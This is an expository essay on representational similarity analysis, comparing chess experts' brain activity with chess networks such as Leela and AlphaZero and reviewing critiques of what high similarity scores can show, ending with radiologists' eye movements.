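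The choice of distance also affects the result. A common choice is the correlation distance, 1 − r, where r is the correlation between two patterns across voxels or units. It ignores the overall strength of a response, so the patterns (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) are at distance zero, although their ordinary (Euclidean) distance is large. Van den Bosch and colleagues warn that the correlation distance can make noise look like a real difference, because two patterns that contain only noise have an r near zero and so a distance of about 1.

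Noise also inflates Euclidean distances, because random errors push two patterns apart more often than together. Researchers can correct for this by measuring each pattern in more than one scanning run. They take the difference between A and B in one run, multiply it voxel by voxel by the same difference in another run, and add up the products. A real difference appears in both runs and so contributes to the sum, while random errors cancel on average.

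### How high could the score have been?

A correlation of 0.31 between a network and brain data can be excellent or poor, depending on how well people's brains match one another. The noise ceiling estimates the best score any model could reach. Researchers calculate its lower bound by correlating each person's distances with the average of everyone else's. For the upper bound, they include that person in the average, which raises the correlation slightly. If the bounds are 0.30 and 0.36, a network that scores 0.31 matches people about as well as they match each other. If the bounds are 0.80 and 0.85, the same network misses most of what people share.

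The researcher also has to decide how far the result should generalise. The usual tests assess whether it would hold for new people looking at the same boards. Van den Bosch and colleagues point out that these tests don't account for chance in the choice of stimuli, and recommend a method that resamples both the people and the stimuli. This matters in chess because a few dozen boards have to represent an enormous number of possible positions.

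### Checkmates in the scanner

Costantino, Bilalic and Op de Beeck (2025), in *Lower-Dimensional, Optimized Representations of High-Level Information in Chess Experts*, used RSA to compare the brains of 20 chess experts and 20 novices. They measured brain activity with functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen levels. The experts had an official or online rating of at least 1800, so the group included strong club players. The novices knew the rules and could recognise a checkmate, but had no training or rating.

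The 40 boards came in pairs. One board in each pair had a checkmate, and the other differed by a single pawn that prevented it. The two boards look almost the same but mean opposite things to a player, which lets the researchers separate appearance from meaning. According to *Science of Chess*, a series on the chess website Lichess, each board appeared for 2.5 seconds, with a one-second gap before the next, and players had to press a button if the current board was better for White than the previous one.

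Costantino and colleagues compared the brain distances with three predicted tables. In each table, two boards are at distance 0 if they share a label and 1 if they don't:

- For visual similarity, only a checkmate and its near-identical partner share a label.
- For checkmate, all the mates share one label and all the other boards share another.
- For strategy, the label depends on the pieces involved and the complexity of the mate, such as a mate by queen and rook or one by knight and bishop.

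Visual similarity matched brain activity about equally well in experts and novices. The checkmate and strategy tables matched brain activity better in experts than in novices, in areas including parts of the parietal lobe, the premotor cortex and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps hold and manipulate information.

Visual similarity had similar scores in experts and novices. Noisier scans should have lowered the novices' score, so this result makes the other differences between the groups more convincing. But only 20 of the 780 pairs of boards are visual partners, compared with 380 that share a checkmate label, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference in how the groups represent appearance.

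The task makes the checkmate result less surprising. Players had to say which board was better, and according to Lichess, experts' answers produced a table very similar to the checkmate one, while novices' answers had no obvious order. Experts were finding the mates in time, and novices mostly weren't. Button presses may also explain some of the difference, because a player who finds the mates will press the button more often for those boards than for the others, and the premotor cortex helps to plan movements.

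The strategy result is more informative because experts' brain activity reflected the strategy categories, although their answers showed no sign of them. Costantino and colleagues acknowledge that these categories have a visual component, since they depend partly on which pieces are on the board. But novices saw the same pieces, so they should have shown an equally strong match if the pieces' appearance were enough to produce it.

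According to a fuller preprint from November 2025, *Low-Dimensional and Optimised Representations of High-Level Information in the Expert Brain*, expertise shifts the content of representations from surface visual features to relations between pieces, and shifts processing from sensory areas to general-purpose networks in the frontal and parietal lobes. "Shift" may overstate the change in content, because Lichess reports that the match with visual similarity didn't differ between the groups in any brain area. This suggests that experts add meaning to the visual information without losing it.

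Eye movements may also contribute to the difference in brain activity, since experts and novices move their eyes differently over a board, and this alone would change activity in visual areas. Hoplab's *fMRI workflow example*, the laboratory's guide to the analysis, reports that the team recorded eye movements during the scans. Comparing experts and novices who looked at similar places would show how much of the difference remains.

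### Do experts' brains use fewer dimensions?

The Leuven studies also measured how many dimensions each brain region uses to tell the boards apart. With 40 boards, the activity patterns are 40 points in a space with as many dimensions as there are voxels. The points might fill many of these dimensions or lie close to a line. Principal component analysis finds the independent directions in which the points vary, and the eigenvalue λ of each direction is the amount of variation along it. The participation ratio is

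PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If four directions have eigenvalues of 4 each, the ratio is 16² / 64 = 4, the number of directions. If the eigenvalues are 13, 1, 1 and 1, the total variation is the same, but the ratio is 256 / 172, or about 1.5, because most of the variation is along one direction. Forty boards can vary in at most 39 directions, so the ratio can't exceed 39.

Experts had a lower participation ratio in most brain regions. Costantino and colleagues interpret this as compression, meaning that experts represent the relevant information in fewer dimensions. The November preprint adds that experts' representations keep the details needed to evaluate a position precisely.

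Less noise also lowers the participation ratio, even without compression. If a brain region has one real direction with a variation of 12, and noise adds 1 to each of the 39 directions, the ratio is 12.6. If the noise is halved, the ratio falls to 6.0, although the region represents chess exactly as before. Experts who understood the boards may have responded to them more consistently, which would leave less noise after averaging. Players also completed between five and ten runs each, and averaging more runs removes more noise, so the comparison is fair only if the two groups completed about the same number. A better test would compute the ratio from only the part of the activity that repeats between runs.

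Costantino and colleagues connect the lower participation ratio with chunks and templates, which also let a player describe a position in fewer units. The result is consistent with chunk and template theory but doesn't test it. A chunk is a particular group of pieces that belong together, and the ratio contains no information about individual pieces. An expert who only sorted the boards into mates and non-mates would have a very low ratio without using chunks.

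Chunking theory could even predict that chess masters represent positions in more dimensions than novices do. Two crowded middle-game positions may look much the same to a novice, while a master might recognise a different template in each, and these extra distinctions could mean more dimensions. Research on other kinds of learning also shows that low dimensionality is not a general sign of skill. *Effective learning is accompanied by high-dimensional and efficient representations of neural activity* (2021) reports that people who learned well about a set of new objects had high-dimensional brain activity.

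A direct test would need boards chosen for the chunks they contain. Some pairs of boards could share five pieces that masters recall together, and other pairs could share five pieces that masters don't group. If masters' brains store chunks, the first kind of pair should produce more similar activity than the second, and this difference should be smaller in novices. Researchers could then run the same boards through a network.

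### The comparison with AlphaZero and Leela

The Leuven group had already included networks in the comparison. In *The Effects of Learning on the Representational Geometry of Skilled Chess Players*, Costantino, Gunay and colleagues (2024) built a network from two parts, which they trained separately and then joined. The first was a version of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, trained to turn a picture of a chessboard into a list of the pieces and their squares. The second was a publicly available copy of AlphaZero's design, trained on labelled examples instead of games against itself.

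They ran 5,000 pictures of boards through the combined network and computed an RDM for each layer. Then they used regression to test how well three properties of the boards predicted each layer's distances: pixel-by-pixel similarity, the number of pieces, and Stockfish's evaluation of the position. Early layers mainly reflected the visual properties, and the influence of the chess evaluation grew in later layers.

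Costantino and colleagues scanned 20 experts and 13 novices as they looked at 40 chess boards, then trained classifiers to read the boards' properties from brain activity. In experts, areas at the back of the brain mainly carried visual information, and areas further forward carried information about strategy and checkmate. The researchers concluded that brains and networks process chess in a similar order, from appearance to meaning. In a 2025 poster, *The effects of learning on the Representational Geometry of Skilled Chess Players*, the same group (Costantino, Gunay and colleagues) calls the similarity "striking".

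The evidence for this is indirect. The group related both network layers and brain regions to properties of boards, but did not correlate the layers with the regions. The properties also differed, since the network analysis used Stockfish's evaluation and the brain analysis used checkmate and type of mate. Two systems can both process a board's appearance first and its meaning later, and still differ in which positions they represent as similar.

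The order in the network is also partly a result of how the researchers built it. Its chess half receives a list of pieces that the visual half has extracted from the picture, so most information about pixels has to be in the visual half. A network trained as a whole to go from a picture to a move could have developed a different order, so finding the same order there would be stronger evidence.

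A direct comparison would use the same 40 boards for both systems. The researcher would compute the 780 distances at each layer, correlate them with the 780 distances in each brain region, and compare the results with the noise ceiling. If the chess layers have learned something like expertise, they should match experts' frontal and parietal areas better than novices'.

The 2024 study linked people and networks more directly by comparing their behaviour. It gave the 40 boards to people online and to two networks: the AlphaZero copy, which was right only 58% of the time on the 5,000 boards, and Leela Chess Zero, which was almost always right. Experts' errors were more like Leela's, while non-experts' errors were more like the AlphaZero copy's. Costantino and colleagues suggest that long training without human labels may be essential for behaving like an expert.

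A strong player and a strong network will agree on most boards because both are usually right. Suppose experts are right on 90% of boards, Leela on 95% and a version of AlphaZero on 58%, and their mistakes are independent. When experts are compared with Leela, one will be right and the other wrong on 14% of boards, compared with 44% for experts and AlphaZero. Experts would look much more like Leela than AlphaZero, even if experts and Leela had no tendency to find the same boards difficult.

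Accuracy explains the non-experts' result less easily. If they are right on 60% of boards and their mistakes are unrelated to either network's, they should differ from Leela on 41% of boards and from AlphaZero on 48%, which would make Leela the closer match for them too. So non-experts' mistakes may resemble AlphaZero's. But if the comparison used averages over groups of boards rather than single answers, similar accuracy would be enough to explain the result. Subtracting the agreement that accuracy alone predicts would show whether the mistakes are in fact similar.

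The two networks differ in strength as well as training. To find out whether training without labels makes a network's errors more like an expert's, the researchers would need to compare two equally strong networks, one trained by self-play and the other on labelled examples.

Researchers can also compare networks with chess players without using brain scans. For each pair of the 15 diagrams in the sorting study by Küchelmann and colleagues, a researcher could count how often players put the two in different groups. This would give 105 distances to correlate with the distances between the same diagrams at each layer of a chess network. Because intermediates sorted the diagrams almost as experts did, the comparison could show whether a network organises tactics like a competent player, but probably not whether it does so like an expert.

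### Experts on birds

Duyck, Martens and colleagues (2021) provide a useful parallel because they scanned the brains of 20 ornithologists and a control group and also asked them to judge how similar various birds were. The ornithologists made finer distinctions, agreed more with one another, and changed their judgements more according to the task. Their brain activity was also more consistent from person to person and corresponded more closely to their judgements, especially in frontal areas.

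In an interview with the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Op de Beeck said that the set included birds of the same species that look very different, often a colourful male and a plainer female. An expert knows that they belong together, but the plumage misleads a non-expert. The chess boards, by contrast, look alike but differ in meaning. A test of a chess network could use both kinds of pair, for example by adding positions that share a winning idea but have few pieces on the same squares.

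Two of the findings complicate any comparison with a network. First, experts agree with one another more than novices do, so their noise ceiling is higher. A network may therefore correlate better with experts just because their data are less noisy. A fair comparison measures how close the network comes to each group's ceiling. Second, experts' judgements depend on the task, so there is no single expert RDM to compare a network with. A master may group two positions together when asked which side is winning, then separate them when asked what to play next.

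### When training on music changes a network

*Musical Training, but not Mere Exposure to Music* (Grasse and Tata, 2026) uses RSA to study what kind of training gives a network a musical concept. Notes an octave apart, such as middle C and the next C up, differ in pitch but sound alike to many listeners. Psychologists call this similarity chroma equivalence and disagree about whether it is innate or learned.

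The researchers fed several audio networks notes from three octaves on 30 recorded instruments and computed an RDM for each instrument. They then compared these RDMs with two idealised tables. In the pitch-height table, the distance between two notes grows with their difference in pitch. In the chroma table, every C is close to every other C.

All the networks reflected pitch height, but none of the ready-made ones reflected chroma, not even one trained on music. Grasse and Tata gave two speech networks further training on 460 hours of music mixed with 460 hours of speech, in which the networks had to fill in hidden parts of the recordings. Chroma still didn't appear, but it did when they trained the networks to transcribe piano music, which means identifying the notes being played at each moment. The training didn't specify that notes an octave apart are related. Chroma didn't appear after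 training on speech recognition, which also uses labels, so the cause was something about transcription rather than labelled training in general.

This experiment is better controlled than the comparison between Leela and AlphaZero because the researchers started from the same networks and changed the training. It suggests that a network's training task can matter more than the content of its data. That would be worth testing in chess by comparing a network trained only to predict legal moves with one of the same size trained to win.

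Grasse and Tata's results are weaker evidence about musicians, because they compared the networks with idealised patterns rather than with data from trained listeners. Their noise ceiling measures how consistent each network is across instruments, not how well people agree. The evidence from people is also mixed. In one study they cite, American participants tended to sing a melody back in a different octave with its chroma intact, and this tendency was stronger among musicians. Members of a relatively isolated Amazonian group did not show it. But another study found that three-month-old infants, who cannot have learned to transcribe piano music, were already sensitive to chroma.

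Matching the chroma table doesn't require musical understanding either. The constant-Q transform matched it using only a fixed formula that splits sound into frequency bands spaced like the notes of a Western scale.

### Do models share ordinary people's concepts?

A network's match with experts may reflect what people in general share rather than expertise. Studies of everyday perception and language give a rough idea of how much networks and people agree when no expertise is involved.

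In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) asked models that process both images and text, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to rate the similarity of every pair of 360 rock photographs from 1 to 9, a total of 64,620 ratings per model. They then used multidimensional scaling, which places similar items close together on a map, to produce an eight-dimensional map for each model. They rotated and stretched each map to fit one based on people's ratings.

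The maps agreed closely on some dimensions. For GPT-4o, the correlation with the human map was 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size, but only 0.32 for how red or green a rock was. When Sanders and colleagues gave GPT-4o's map ten dimensions instead of eight, the red-green correlation rose to 0.80. The model contained this information, but it was spread over dimensions that the smaller map left out.

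Representational similarity analysis (RSA) can make a match look poorer than it is. Two people may both judge rocks by lightness and grain size, but if one cares mostly about lightness and the other mostly about grain size, their judged distances between rocks will correlate weakly even though they use the same two concepts. Comparing dimension by dimension reveals the agreement, but rotating and stretching the dimensions to align them also gives the model several chances to fit, so it helps to check the fitted map against something else people do.

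Sanders and colleagues tested the maps on data from people who had learned to sort 120 of the rocks into ten geological categories. They fed each map into a standard model of categorisation, in which a person assigns a rock to the category whose known examples it most resembles. The maps from GPT-4o and Llama 4 predicted people's answers, including their mistakes, better than the map from people's own similarity ratings. They suggest that the models capture a cleaned-up version of human perception. A more mundane explanation is that the human map was noisy, because most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings. More human ratings would show which explanation is right.

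These results are based on the ratings that the models gave, not their activations. A model could have learned from text how people describe rocks and used that knowledge to rate them, even if its internal processing of the image is organised differently. Sanders and colleagues did measure distances between internal activations for some simpler vision networks. These distances matched people's ratings less well, and the match was worst for networks trained only to classify images.

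For language, how well models match brains depends on the kind of meaning. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026), 20 people and five language models rated 766 Mandarin words on ten aspects of meaning, such as space, time, emotion and causality. The words came from eight stories that one person told and 22 others listened to while a scanner recorded the magnetic fields from their brains. Both sets of ratings helped explain how the listeners' brain activity followed the speaker's, beyond what the sound of the speech could explain.

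Larger models came closer to people overall, but the ratings were organised differently even where overall scores were similar. The gaps between models and people were widest for emotion, whether a word refers to something alive, and how social its meaning is. Hong and colleagues had expected this, since people learn such meanings partly from experience that text only describes. The models they tested, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, are now well behind the best, so the size of the gaps may have changed.

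## When does a high similarity score mislead?

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances between representations without testing what produces them, so a network could get a high similarity score with a chess master while responding to quite different features of the board.

*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2023) reports four studies demonstrating two ways a similarity score can mislead. In the mimic effect, systems that work differently have similar geometries (patterns of distances). In the modulation effect, the score for the same two systems changes with the stimuli.

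### From two formulas to the visual cortex

The first study used points on a plane and two systems whose workings the researchers knew exactly. For points **x** and **y**, the systems compute these similarities:

- System 1: exp(−|**x** − **y**|² / 2σ²), which depends on the straight-line distance between the points (σ sets how quickly similarity fades).
- System 2: **x**·**y** / (|**x**| |**y**|), which depends only on the angle between them as seen from the origin.

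In the first dataset, the points formed two clusters, centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1). The centres are 9.9 units and 76° apart, so both systems separated the clusters, and their similarity tables were highly correlated. In the second dataset, the formulas were the same but the centres were (1, 1) and (8, 8). These are also 9.9 units apart, but they lie in the same direction from the origin, so System 2 barely separated the clusters and the correlation was low.

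The second study used networks that sort photographs into ten categories, such as dogs and ships. Dujmović and colleagues trained one network normally and others on photographs in which the position of a single altered pixel indicated the category. The networks trained on the altered photographs learned to use only the pixel. They classified almost perfectly when it was there and performed near chance when it wasn't.

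In one version, the researchers chose the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them matched the distances between categories in the normal network. If the normal network represented dogs and cats similarly, the dog pixel was close to the cat pixel. On images with these pixels, the pixel-reading network's RSA score against the normal network was about as high as the score between two normal networks. The score was much lower when the positions didn't match these distances, and every version scored low on images without the pixels.

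The third study replaced the normal network with recordings from two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. A network that read only a small white patch matched the monkeys as well as a normally trained network did. However, the monkeys had seen the photographs without patches, and the researchers had used the monkeys' data to position the patches. The study shows that a high score can't rule out such a confound, but it doesn't show that one is likely to occur by accident.

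The fourth study is more worrying because its researchers placed the pixels by hand, without using brain data. They used a well-known set of 92 images that fall into a hierarchy: animate or inanimate, then human or animal, then face or body. The pixel positions followed this hierarchy, with all the animate categories close together, for example. Networks that read these pixels matched human visual cortex as well as a normally trained network did. When the pixels were placed at random, the match was significantly worse.

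Many ordinary features follow the same hierarchy. Dogs are more like cats than like ships in shape, colour and texture, so a network that uses texture could score as similar to a brain that uses shape. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that this explains any published result. They object to inferring a shared mechanism from two tables that both come from complex systems, when nobody knows which features produced the tables. They don't object to comparing brain data with a table built from an explicit hypothesis, as the Leuven researchers did for checkmate and strategy.

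### When a piece-counter resembles a master

The same thing could easily happen in chess. Suppose a researcher shows a master 40 boards, of which 20 contain a mating threat. The master's brain responds similarly to two boards if both have a threat or neither does, and differently otherwise. The researcher compares the master with a network that only counts pieces.

Every board in this invented example has either 12 or 24 pieces. Of the 20 boards with a threat, 18 have 12 pieces, and of the 20 without, 18 have 24. This is how the 780 pairs of boards divide:

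| | Different piece counts | Same piece count |
|---|---|---|
| Master treats as different | 328 | 72 |
| Master treats as similar | 72 | 308 |

The correlation is (328 × 308 − 72 × 72) / (400 × 380), or 0.63, even though the network can't recognise a threat. If the proportions were 16 out of 20 instead of 18 out of 20, the correlation would fall to 0.34 without any change in the master or the network. The example therefore shows both the modulation effect and the mimic effect.

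Matched pairs solve this problem. If each board with a threat has a partner with the same number of pieces and no threat, piece count no longer predicts a threat. With ten boards of each size in both groups, the correlation is −0.03. The Leuven boards came in pairs that differed by one pawn, so piece count can hardly explain why experts' brain activity matched the checkmate table.

Matching each board that has a threat with a similar board that has none removes only the confounds the researcher has thought of. Suppose the researcher makes every partner board by moving a pawn to a square between the attacking piece and the king. Now every board with a threat has an open line to the king, and none of the others do. A network that detects only open lines would correlate perfectly with the chess master's judgments of threat.

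The researcher could add boards with an open line but no threat, and boards where a knight threatens mate without an open line. Even then, the network might be using the number of squares the king can move to. Each new control makes the test stricter, but it can also make the boards less like those in real games, and masters' perceptual advantage depends on realistic positions.

It is more efficient to identify the plausible explanations and choose boards for which they predict different results. Comparing a crowded board that has a mating threat with an almost empty one that doesn't would quickly distinguish detecting the threat from counting pieces. Dujmović and colleagues recommend stimuli of this kind, and do so again in a shorter paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024). In vision research, *Feature accentuation along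 the encoding axes of IT neurons* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used specially designed images to reveal differences between models and brains that high prediction scores had hidden.

### Confounds in real data

Researchers have found at least one such confound in a widely used benchmark. Brain-Score ranks networks partly by how well their activations predict the responses of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. It uses regression rather than RSA, but a confound can inflate either kind of score. One of its datasets contains images of objects on random backgrounds. In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) showed networks the same objects in the same poses as the monkeys saw, but on different backgrounds. The share of variance explained fell by more than half for all four networks they tested.

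If the monkeys' neurons and the networks both respond to backgrounds, the original match still reflects a real similarity. But the benchmark is supposed to measure how well networks model object recognition, and much of the score came from something other than the object.

A statistical correction can help when researchers know the confound. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues focused on one such confound, similarity in the input. Two images that are alike pixel by pixel usually produce similar activations in the early layers of any network, even an untrained one. Cui, Kumar and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a close relative of RSA, to compare the first layers of two networks whose weights they had scrambled with random noise. The score was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 for a trained network and a further-trained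 version of it.

Their correction removes the part of each network's similarity table that the input predicts:

adjusted table = original table − α × input table

Regression determines α separately for each network. After the correction, the trained pair scored higher than the random pair (0.72 versus 0.43), as one would expect.

Cui and colleagues also measured how often pairs of trained networks scored clearly higher than random pairs. Averaged over the networks' depth, the correction raised this rate from 24% to 50% for CKA and from 2% to 25% for RSA. In the last four blocks of layers, neither measure distinguished the two kinds of pair, with or without the correction. Cui and colleagues suggest that the trained networks really did differ there, because they had learned to recognise different classes of image.

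In chess, the input table could record how many squares match between each pair of boards. Subtracting this table would probably remove only part of the effect of piece count, because boards with equally many pieces can have them on different squares. A researcher who suspected piece count could subtract that too, but Dujmović and colleagues point out that complex stimuli contain many unidentified confounds. Subtracting input similarity can also hide some real agreement, for example if masters and networks both respond to a pawn structure that is plainly visible in the input.

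### Why do so many networks score well?

A high similarity score doesn't show that a network works like a brain if networks with very different designs score about as high. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, compared nine image-recognition networks, which had from 8 to 201 layers, with brain scans of 24 people looking at 62 images. They reweighted each network's features to fit part of the brain data, then tested the result on different people and images. Afterward, the networks differed from one another no more than people did. When they didn't reweight the features within each layer, 8 of the 36 pairs of networks differed by more than that.

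Before fitting, untrained networks explained on average 12% of the variance that a perfect model could explain, and trained ones about 20%. Fitting the weights of the networks' features raised these figures to 21% and 48%. So fitting random features improved the match to the brain about as much as training the network to recognise objects. Networks that were better at recognising objects didn't match the brain significantly better.

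Storrs and colleagues conclude that what the networks share, such as many layers of filters that each cover a small part of the image, matters more than their differences. They may be right, or the test may have been too weak to detect differences that matter. Conwell and colleagues, cited in *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), also found that very different designs reached similar scores, and that the variety of a network's training images influenced the scores most consistently.

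The noise ceiling partly answers these doubts. A network that scores far below it is clearly missing something, but reaching it doesn't prove a shared mechanism, because a confound can also produce a high score. The ceiling is also hard to measure precisely. Three of the fitted networks were statistically indistinguishable from its lower bound, even though the average fitted network explained less than half of the explainable variance.

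A single score also doesn't show which features produced the match. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.55 between a network's similarity table and one based on people's judgements of objects. The match was as high as 0.80 for a few of the underlying dimensions and much weaker for others. In chess, it would help to compare the master with simple models, such as a piece-counter and an untrained network, as well as with strong networks. If the simple models score nearly as well as Leela, then Leela's score is poor evidence of expertise.

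### Which measures track behaviour?

Some measures of similarity may be less misleading than others. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared 19 vision networks. They measured how similar each pair was internally and how similar the pair's answers and mistakes were on 20 sets of images. They then calculated how closely the two sets of results agreed.

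| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | The shapes of two sets of points after rotating one to fit the other | 0.70 |
| CKA | The similarities between stimuli in each system | 0.66 |
| RSA | The rank order of those similarities | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | How well one system's activations predict the other's | 0.30 |
| Canonical correlation analysis | The directions along which the two systems' activations correlate best | 0.22 |

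The measures that preserve overall geometry did best. Linear predictivity did poorly because it is too flexible. It can predict an untrained network's activations well from a trained network's, even though the two networks behave quite differently. This is a good reason to prefer RSA to linear predictivity for claims about behaviour, and to try Procrustes distance or CKA as well.

The ranking has two weaknesses. First, Bo and colleagues got each network's answers by training a simple linear classifier on its activations, and this method may favour measures of geometry. They acknowledge that reading out the answers another way could change the results. Second, some of their networks were untrained, and the three best measures were also the best at separating trained from untrained networks. Some of the correlation may come from that easy distinction.

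A measure that tracks behaviour on average can still fail in a particular case. Cloos and colleagues (cited by Bo and colleagues) generated artificial data to match brain activity as closely as possible. The data got high scores on CKA and linear predictivity even when they didn't encode the information needed for the task.

As of late 2026, no one seems to have directly rebutted Dujmović and colleagues' four studies, but some later researchers have proposed narrower comparisons. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), which cites their work, presents a measure intended to capture only the similarity relevant to the task. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing how two systems respond to changes in a stimulus, as well as which stimuli they treat as alike. A chess version could test whether adding a defender changes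 a master's brain activity and a network's activations in corresponding ways. A piece-counter would respond the same way to any added piece, so this test would be harder for it to pass.

### Can the same geometry come from different mechanisms?

Even with perfect stimuli, RSA can't show how a network produces its geometry. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* by training small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Some networks had an extra training goal that pushed each neuron to specialise in one digit, while neurons in the ordinary networks responded to several. Both kinds of network were about 98.5% accurate.

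The specialised networks had an average RSA score of 0.961 against the ordinary ones, no different from the baseline of 0.958. CKA was 0.976 in both cases. But a measure that compares how neurons respond, rather than how stimuli relate to one another, fell from 0.958 to 0.502. The specialised networks also got fewer heavily blurred digits right, 28% compared with 32% for the ordinary ones.

Two chess networks could have almost identical similarity tables even if one had a neuron for king safety and the other spread the same information over hundreds of neurons. A match between a master's brain and a whole layer therefore isn't evidence for the name a researcher has given to one neuron or direction in that layer. Bertram and colleagues don't think this limitation invalidates RSA, but they argue that researchers should report how a system is organised internally as well as what information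 they can read from it.

A low RSA score can also mislead, by exaggerating how much two systems differ. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four neurons that encode a direction on a circle. Each neuron responds most strongly to one direction, and these preferred directions are 90° apart. If the four test stimuli are at the preferred directions, each stimulus activates one neuron, and the similarity between neighbouring stimuli is 0. If all the preferred directions rotate by 45°, each stimulus activates two neurons, and the similarity rises to 0.5. Despite these different similarities, one can recover every direction perfectly from either code, so the two are equally useful. The problem arises when the stimuli have a symmetry that doesn't matter for the task. A chessboard has few such symmetries, so the problem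 may be less important in chess.

Philosophers of science call the general problem underdetermination, meaning that the same evidence fits several explanations. To explain how a system recognises something, a researcher has to identify its working parts and what they do, but many arrangements of parts can produce the same geometry. The choice of distance measure makes this worse, because correlation distance and Euclidean distance rest on different assumptions about whether the system uses the overall strength of a response.

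The choice of distance measure can change a study's conclusion. Ramírez and colleagues compared two hypotheses about neurons in a face-selective brain area. Either each neuron prefers one view of a face, or it responds alike to mirror-image views, such as 45° to the left and 45° to the right. Correlation distance favoured the first hypothesis, but with Euclidean distance the two fitted equally well. To settle such a question, researchers would need to find out whether later brain areas use the overall strength of the response. The best test would be to change the activity and observe the effect on behaviour.

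One defence of RSA relies on holism, the view that a brain state gets its meaning from its relations to other states in the same brain. On this view, two systems with the same geometry represent the world in the same way by definition. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, an earlier version of Dujmović and colleagues' paper, connects RSA to a 1990s debate about holism. The philosopher Paul Churchland argued that one could compare two people's representations of an object by comparing positions in the space of their brain activity. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore were prominent critics of that approach.

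Dujmović and colleagues reply that the modulation effect is a problem even for holists, because a single score can't establish that two systems share a geometry if they match on one set of stimuli but not on another. They add that psychologists usually want to know whether the brain is using shape or texture, and the two can't be distinguished under holism.

A stronger but more modest defence of similarity scores comes from the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues, who argue that a representation's geometry indicates which distinctions later stages of processing can easily read, regardless of which neurons carry them. If the chess network Leela and human masters treated the same positions as alike across many kinds of position, with the obvious confounds controlled, this would be good evidence that they organise chess similarly, but weak evidence that they do so by the same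 steps.

### Does it help if several methods agree?

When one method is in doubt, researchers often add others, as Dujmović and colleagues recommend. But Ramirez (2026), in *Why “Convergent Evidence” and “Representational Similarity Analysis” Fail as Methodological Principles*, argues that "convergent evidence" is logically incoherent as a general test of whether a conclusion is valid.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that projecting a set of points at random into fewer dimensions roughly preserves the distances between them, provided enough dimensions remain. The lemma would justify comparing distances from brain scans with distances from electrodes or networks if each were a random projection of the same underlying points, but Ramirez points out that brain measurements aren't random projections. A scanner averages over many neurons, and researchers then normalise the data in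 ways that can change the distances. Similar results from representational similarity analysis (RSA) can therefore support incompatible conclusions about the neural code, and different but plausible assumptions about noise can reverse a conclusion.

Agreement between methods is weak evidence if they share a source of error. In the example with 40 boards, RSA would make the piece-counter look like a master. CKA probably would too, and a probe trained to detect mating threats from the piece count would be right on 36 of the 40 boards. All three results would come from the same flaw in the choice of boards.

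Matched boards, a causal test on the network and a comparison of mistakes can all fail, but for different reasons, so a confound that distorted one would be less likely to distort the others. Ramirez's conclusion is therefore too strong if it means that agreement never helps. Ramirez proposes instead to model explicitly how a proposed neural code, the noise and the measuring process would together produce the data. For chess, researchers would simulate the brain scans they should expect if masters store chunks, and those they should expect if masters only register material and threats. If both simulations produced the same similarity table, scanning more masters with the same boards wouldn't help decide between the two explanations.

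## Can radiologists' eye movements validate a medical model?

Eye-tracking lets researchers compare a radiologist with a model within a single image, whereas representational similarity analysis compares how two systems arrange a whole set of images. A researcher records where a radiologist looks on a chest X-ray, estimates which parts of the same X-ray contributed most to the model's diagnosis, and measures how well the two agree. If a feature named "pleural effusion" responds to the bottom corners of the lungs, where fluid collects and where radiologists look for it, the name seems more credible.

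As in chess, this comparison assumes that people use what they look at. But experiments show that radiologists can look straight at something large without noticing it, and that they also pick up information from places they aren't looking at.

### What a radiologist sees in a fifth of a second

Kundel and Nodine showed radiologists chest films for 200 milliseconds, too short for their eyes to move to a second place. The radiologists still detected 70% of the abnormalities, according to the review *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2017). In another experiment, experts detected some lung nodules 15° (roughly one and a half fist-widths at arm's length) from the point they were looking at.

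Experts also find abnormalities quickly, even when they have time to search. Eye-tracking studies of mammogram readers found that some looked at a cancer within about a second of seeing the image, and one group of researchers wrote that the best readers "jumped directly to the cancer". Experts typically point the sharp centre of their vision at only 15–20% of an image. However, Donovan and Litchfield found no significant difference between experts and novices in how soon they looked at an abnormality, perhaps because their X-rays contained subtler abnormalities or because they tested too few people.

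The usual explanation is the holistic processing account. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* describes its oldest version, the global-focal search model, in which an expert first compares the whole image with stored knowledge of how normal and abnormal images look. Anything that deviates from the normal pattern attracts the eyes, and the expert examines it closely to decide whether it is suspicious. Novices lack this knowledge and have to search piece by piece. Sheridan and Reingold connect the account with chunks and templates, because an expert who recognises large patterns could take in more of an image at each fixation. The skill also seems as specialised as chess memory, because radiologists are no better than other people at finding the character Waldo in a picture.

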